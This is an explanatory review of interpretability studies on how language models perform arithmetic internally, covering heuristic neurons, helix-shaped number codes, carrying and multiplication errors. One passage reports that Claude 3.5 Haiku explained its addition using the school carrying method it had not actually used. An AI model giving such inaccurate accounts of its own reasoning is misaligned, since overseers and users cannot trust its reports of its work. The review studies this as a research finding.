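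The researchers then repeated the replacements one neuron at a time. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to get the answers right. Most of these neurons were active on recognisable sets of problems:

- Range: one number, or the result, lies in a certain interval, such as 150 to 180.
- Remainder: one number, or the result, leaves a certain remainder, as when the result is divisible by 8.
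- Digit pattern: for example, the result has a 6 in the tens place.
- Equal numbers: for example, both numbers in a subtraction are the same, so the answer is 0.
- Several results: in division, the neuron supports a few unrelated answers.

Many neurons also raise the scores of the answers that fit their rule. One neuron in the smaller Llama model does this for answers between 150 and 180, and so supports 158 as the answer to 226 − 68. Suppose that two other rules support answers ending in 8 and answers with a 5 in the tens place, and that each rule adds one point:

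| Possible answer | From 150 to 180 | Ends in 8 | 5 in the tens place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No single rule determines the answer, but together they do. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, with unequal weights.

A neuron counted as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60 per cent of the problems on which the neuron was most active or contributed most to the right answer. By this standard, 91 per cent of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. The researchers devised the rules by looking at activity patterns, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

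They tested the rules in two ways. First, they switched off all the neurons for one rule and compared the model's accuracy on problems the rule covered with its accuracy on other problems. Accuracy on the covered problems fell by 29 points on average, from about 95 per cent, and it generally fell less on the others. Second, they used only a problem's numbers and its right answer to predict which neurons the model would need. Switching off those neurons lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. The rules assigned to a neuron therefore predict which problems the model needs it for.

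The smaller Llama model got 97 per cent of additions and 84 per cent of multiplications right, whereas GPT-J got only 23 per cent of additions right. In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems answered wrongly had more relevant neurons on average, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. But those neurons together gave the right answer slightly less support.

Nikankin and colleagues also examined saved versions of Pythia from different points in training. The rules accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. Earlier in training, the neurons that would still follow the same rules at the end provided, on average, 79 per cent of the rules' contribution. This is unlike grokking, where a general method takes over from memorised answers.

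"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" (Nikankin et al., 2024) concludes that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. The experiments support the paper's description of what individual neurons do. However, a neuron that is active when the result ends in 8 must either receive information that already combines the last digits of both numbers or combine them itself. Combining those digits is a large part of doing the sum, and describing when the neuron is active does not explain how the model does it.

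### Numbers on a helix

Part of the explanation is how models represent numbers. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning it on addition. The model got 99.7 per cent of new problems right. In its middle layers, the provisional answer was often within 10 of the right one but rarely exact, and later layers corrected it.

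In the main example, the model adds 15 and 93. Its support for each possible answer is a sum of waves along the number line. A long wave raises support for all numbers near 108. A wave with period 2 raises it for even numbers, one with period 5 for 103, 108 and 113, and one with period 10 for 98, 108 and 118. Five waves were enough to single out 108. The long waves don't need to be precise, because the short ones distinguish between nearby numbers.

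This method depended on pretraining. The same network trained on addition from random weights used only the long waves and was less accurate. It reached 100 per cent accuracy when it was given the pretrained vectors for number tokens at the start of training.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar codes in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without any extra training. They describe a number *a* by nine quantities:

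*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity gives the number's position on a line, and the rest give its positions on four circles. Combining the line with one circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, on which numbers ten apart might sit directly above one another.

To test whether GPT-J uses this code, they changed the first number in a problem, then replaced the model's activations at that number with the helix for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original activations themselves, 6.13 for a standard nine-dimensional summary of them, and 3.09 for a code made of powers of *a*. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. The code therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses to add numbers below 100.

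According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads in GPT-J copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into a token. They call this the clock algorithm, after the method in the small network. (In GPT-2-XL, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that attention did most of the work on remainders.)

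The account has two gaps. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the model combines the sines and cosines, and they note that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it in the small network either. The helix also does less well outside addition and subtraction. When the task was to divide a number by 5 or multiply it by 1.5, the standard summary preserved more of what the model used than the helix did.

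### 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer. In the other, a feature that is active for numbers ending in 6 and 9 promotes answers ending in 5, like an entry in an addition table. The estimate can be off by up to four and 95 will still be the nearest number that ends in 5.

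When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, but it had not computed the sum that way. The explanation presumably reflects the many accounts of carrying in its training text, since next-token prediction does not specifically train a model to describe its own activations. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of which algorithm it uses.

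### Six months after August

A model with a general method for addition should be able to use it outside written sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Goodfire, the company behind much of the work, explains in an informal account, *a geometric calculator*, that the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Although months form a circle in the model's activations, it doesn't find the answer by moving halfway round that circle, which is what the small network would do.

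The researchers showed this by copying activations between prompts. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own. Similar transfers worked at least 40 per cent of the time for weekdays and hours. Copying from a question about months into a sum produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never produced a month.

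Some of the model's mistakes come from the last step, converting the sum to a month. For example, it failed to say which month is twenty months after October, but the transferred activations contained the correct sum, 30. The correct sum was present in 63 per cent of the transfers from month questions that the model got wrong.

At the last position, the circle of months appears only around layers 22 to 25, after the model has done the addition in layer 18. This fits the earlier finding that edits along the curve of weekdays work at layer 28 of the same model. The circle contributes to the answer, but the model does not do the addition on it.

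The addition in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, 0.2 per cent of the layer's neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. Nearly all the neurons that mattered for questions about months, weekdays and hours were among the 28. This is better evidence of a general method than accuracy on more sums would be, because the same mechanism handles questions that look quite different. But Feucht and colleagues tested only one model, and only questions that count forwards.

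### Two descriptions of the same neurons

The bag-of-heuristics and clock accounts are largely compatible at the level of individual neurons. A neuron that supports answers from 150 to 180 can contribute to a long wave, while one that supports even answers contributes to a wave with period 2. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group contributes to the circle with the same period. One neuron in the period-2 group is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and another when two even numbers make an even sum, so each follows a rule that covers only some problems. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two neurons, the model's predictions shifted towards neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

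As with Othello-GPT's pattern neurons, the question is whether a short description can generate all these narrow rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark came close to testing this. They fitted the same kind of formula, a sum of waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, to the inputs of each of the most important 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons. Each formula used 27 adjustable numbers to describe a neuron's input on 10,000 problems. When the formulas supplied these neurons' inputs and all other neurons were held at their average, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real inputs.

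That is good evidence for a shared scheme, but each neuron still had its own fitted numbers, and the fit did not reproduce a quarter of the performance. It also does not show how the model gets from the two separate helices to the helix for the sum. Llama's neurons may partly explain this step. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, and in about 17 of the 28 neurons, one weighted sum depends on the starting month or hour and the other on the number to be added. The cosine identity requires such products. On plain addition problems, however, none of the 28 neurons separates the two inputs this way.

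Nikankin and colleagues contrast the models' imperfect accuracy with a true algorithm, but a clock algorithm with slightly noisy angles would also make mistakes. Their case is stronger for operations other than addition. On average, about 45 per cent of the neurons important for one operation are not important for another, and the helix fits multiplication and division less well. The evidence favours one common scheme for sums of small numbers, with many narrow neurons contributing to it, though a bag of heuristics may still describe the other operations better.

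None of this shows that the models could add numbers they had never encountered. The tests used small numbers, nearly all of them single tokens that are common in text, so a model could have learned the code for each one separately.

### Why number codes have periods of 2, 5 and 10

People write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than 51 or 103, so the frequencies of numbers in text already have peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same peaks in every language model they examined and in static word embeddings. The peaks alone are therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything useful about numbers. Static embeddings raised the same problem for maps of the world.

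A stricter test is whether a linear probe can recover a number's remainder from its token vector. Fu and colleagues trained networks with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text, altering the data in some runs. The table shows how well probes recovered the remainder after division by 10, from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

| Network and training data | Probe score |
|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary text | 85 |
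| Transformer, at most one number per sequence | 45 |
| Transformer, numbers exchanged between texts | 29 |
| Transformer, each number redrawn at random by frequency | about 0 |
| Word2vec (static embedding), ordinary text | 29 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network), ordinary text | about 0 |

All of these had the peaks. Whether the remainders were usable depended on the words around each number and on the other numbers nearby, and the transformer extracted more from this information than Word2vec did. Accuracy on remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance even with ordinary text.

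A transformer can also learn the code from addition. One trained only on adding numbers of up to nine digits learned the remainders almost perfectly, while one trained on sums that fit in a single token did not. A nine-digit number takes three tokens of three digits each, so the network has to add modulo 1,000 to predict each token of the answer, and 1,000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10. Sums that fit in a single token don't require modular addition.

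Fu and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including those by Nanda and Zhou, for inferring from peaks that a network had learned modular structure. The criticism applies to the evidence from peaks, but not to the studies' editing experiments, which showed that the periodic codes affect the answers.

### Carrying in longer sums

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to find where the parts of a sum become readable. The probes could detect the form of a four-digit problem (such as *a* + *a*) by about layer 14. By about layer 19, they could detect whether each column produces a carry and identify the sum. They could reliably read the separate digits of the answer only after about layer 28. The right answer first became the model's top prediction between layers 23 and 31.

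The probes for the whole sum succeed before the probes for its digits, whereas column addition finds the digits first. This order may be due to the probes as much as to the model. The probes for the sum only had to choose among ten consecutive numbers, such as 500 to 509, so finding the last digit was enough. They also had more training examples than the probes for digits. Yan presents the stages as correlations and did not edit the activations, so it is unknown whether the model uses the carries that the probes found.

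Errors give another kind of evidence about carrying. A model writes an answer from left to right, so it has to anticipate any carry from the columns to the right. In 27 + 52, the last digits add up to 9, just short of a carry. If the model represents this as 0.9 of a carry and a little noise pushes it past 1, the answer will be 89 instead of 79. In 21 + 52, the last digits add up to only 3, so the same noise would not change the answer. In 2026, Wen and colleagues found this pattern in ten-digit addition. Errors were concentrated where the columns to the right fell just short of a carry or barely produced one, and the wrong digits were typically off by one.

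### Errors in multiplication

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, October 2026) tested five small language models on 16,991 multiplication problems, from one digit by one digit up to three digits by four. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. Wen and colleagues' account of carrying fitted the errors of the main model, Qwen3.5-2B, worse than a flat line did. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote nearly always had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one.

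| Model | Products right | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Chance is about 45 per cent. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models keep track of parity more reliably than of exact digits.

If the last digit is right too, the product is right modulo 20, and that remainder is much easier to compute than the product. For 47 × 23, the factors leave remainders of 7 and 3, and 7 × 3 = 21 leaves 1, so the answer, 1,081, must end in 01, 21, 41, 61 or 81. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were also off by only 1.1 per cent on average. Its typical wrong answer was thus about the right size and had a tens digit of the right parity. One would expect this if separate partial calculations contributed to the answer,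 but not if the model did long multiplication with an occasional slip in carrying.

The pattern is strong in only one model, though, and absent from the two outside the Qwen family, which may have been too inaccurate to show it. In the highest columns of the largest products, most of Qwen3.5-2B's errors were off by one, so carrying probably does cause some of the errors. Bolton and colleagues did not look inside the models, leaving edits and probes to future work.

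### One step or written working

All these results concern answers that a model gives without showing its working. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can compute for each token, however large the numbers are. Writing out the working lets it spread a longer calculation over many tokens. To multiply 47 by 23, for example, it can write 47 × 20 = 940, then 47 × 3 = 141, and then add the two. Each line becomes input for the next, so the text holds the intermediate results and the model has to do only small calculations in its activations. It can follow the school method exactly this way, even if its one-step answers come from overlapping estimates and remainders.

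A model can use one method when it writes out its working and another when it answers in one step, so a correct answer with working is not evidence about how the model calculates in one step. A wrong one-step answer shows only that the model did not carry out the algorithm in its activations, and the model may still have the algorithm. A model that passes the problem to a calculator or a program needs neither method and only has to write the problem down correctly.

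Small current models are still unreliable at multiplying larger numbers in one step. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6 per cent of products right when neither factor had more than two digits, but only 26.5 per cent when both had three. Gemma 4 E2B got 2.6 per cent of those larger products right. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 2024 could already do easier problems, getting 99 per cent of products right when the answer was below 1,000. None of these studies measured how well the largest models of late 2026 multiply without working.

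Arithmetic is much less of an obstacle when models can write out their working and use tools. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models have improved at arithmetic and often use tools for larger calculations, though they still make mistakes. They add that AI has resolved some of Paul Erdős's open problems and produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.
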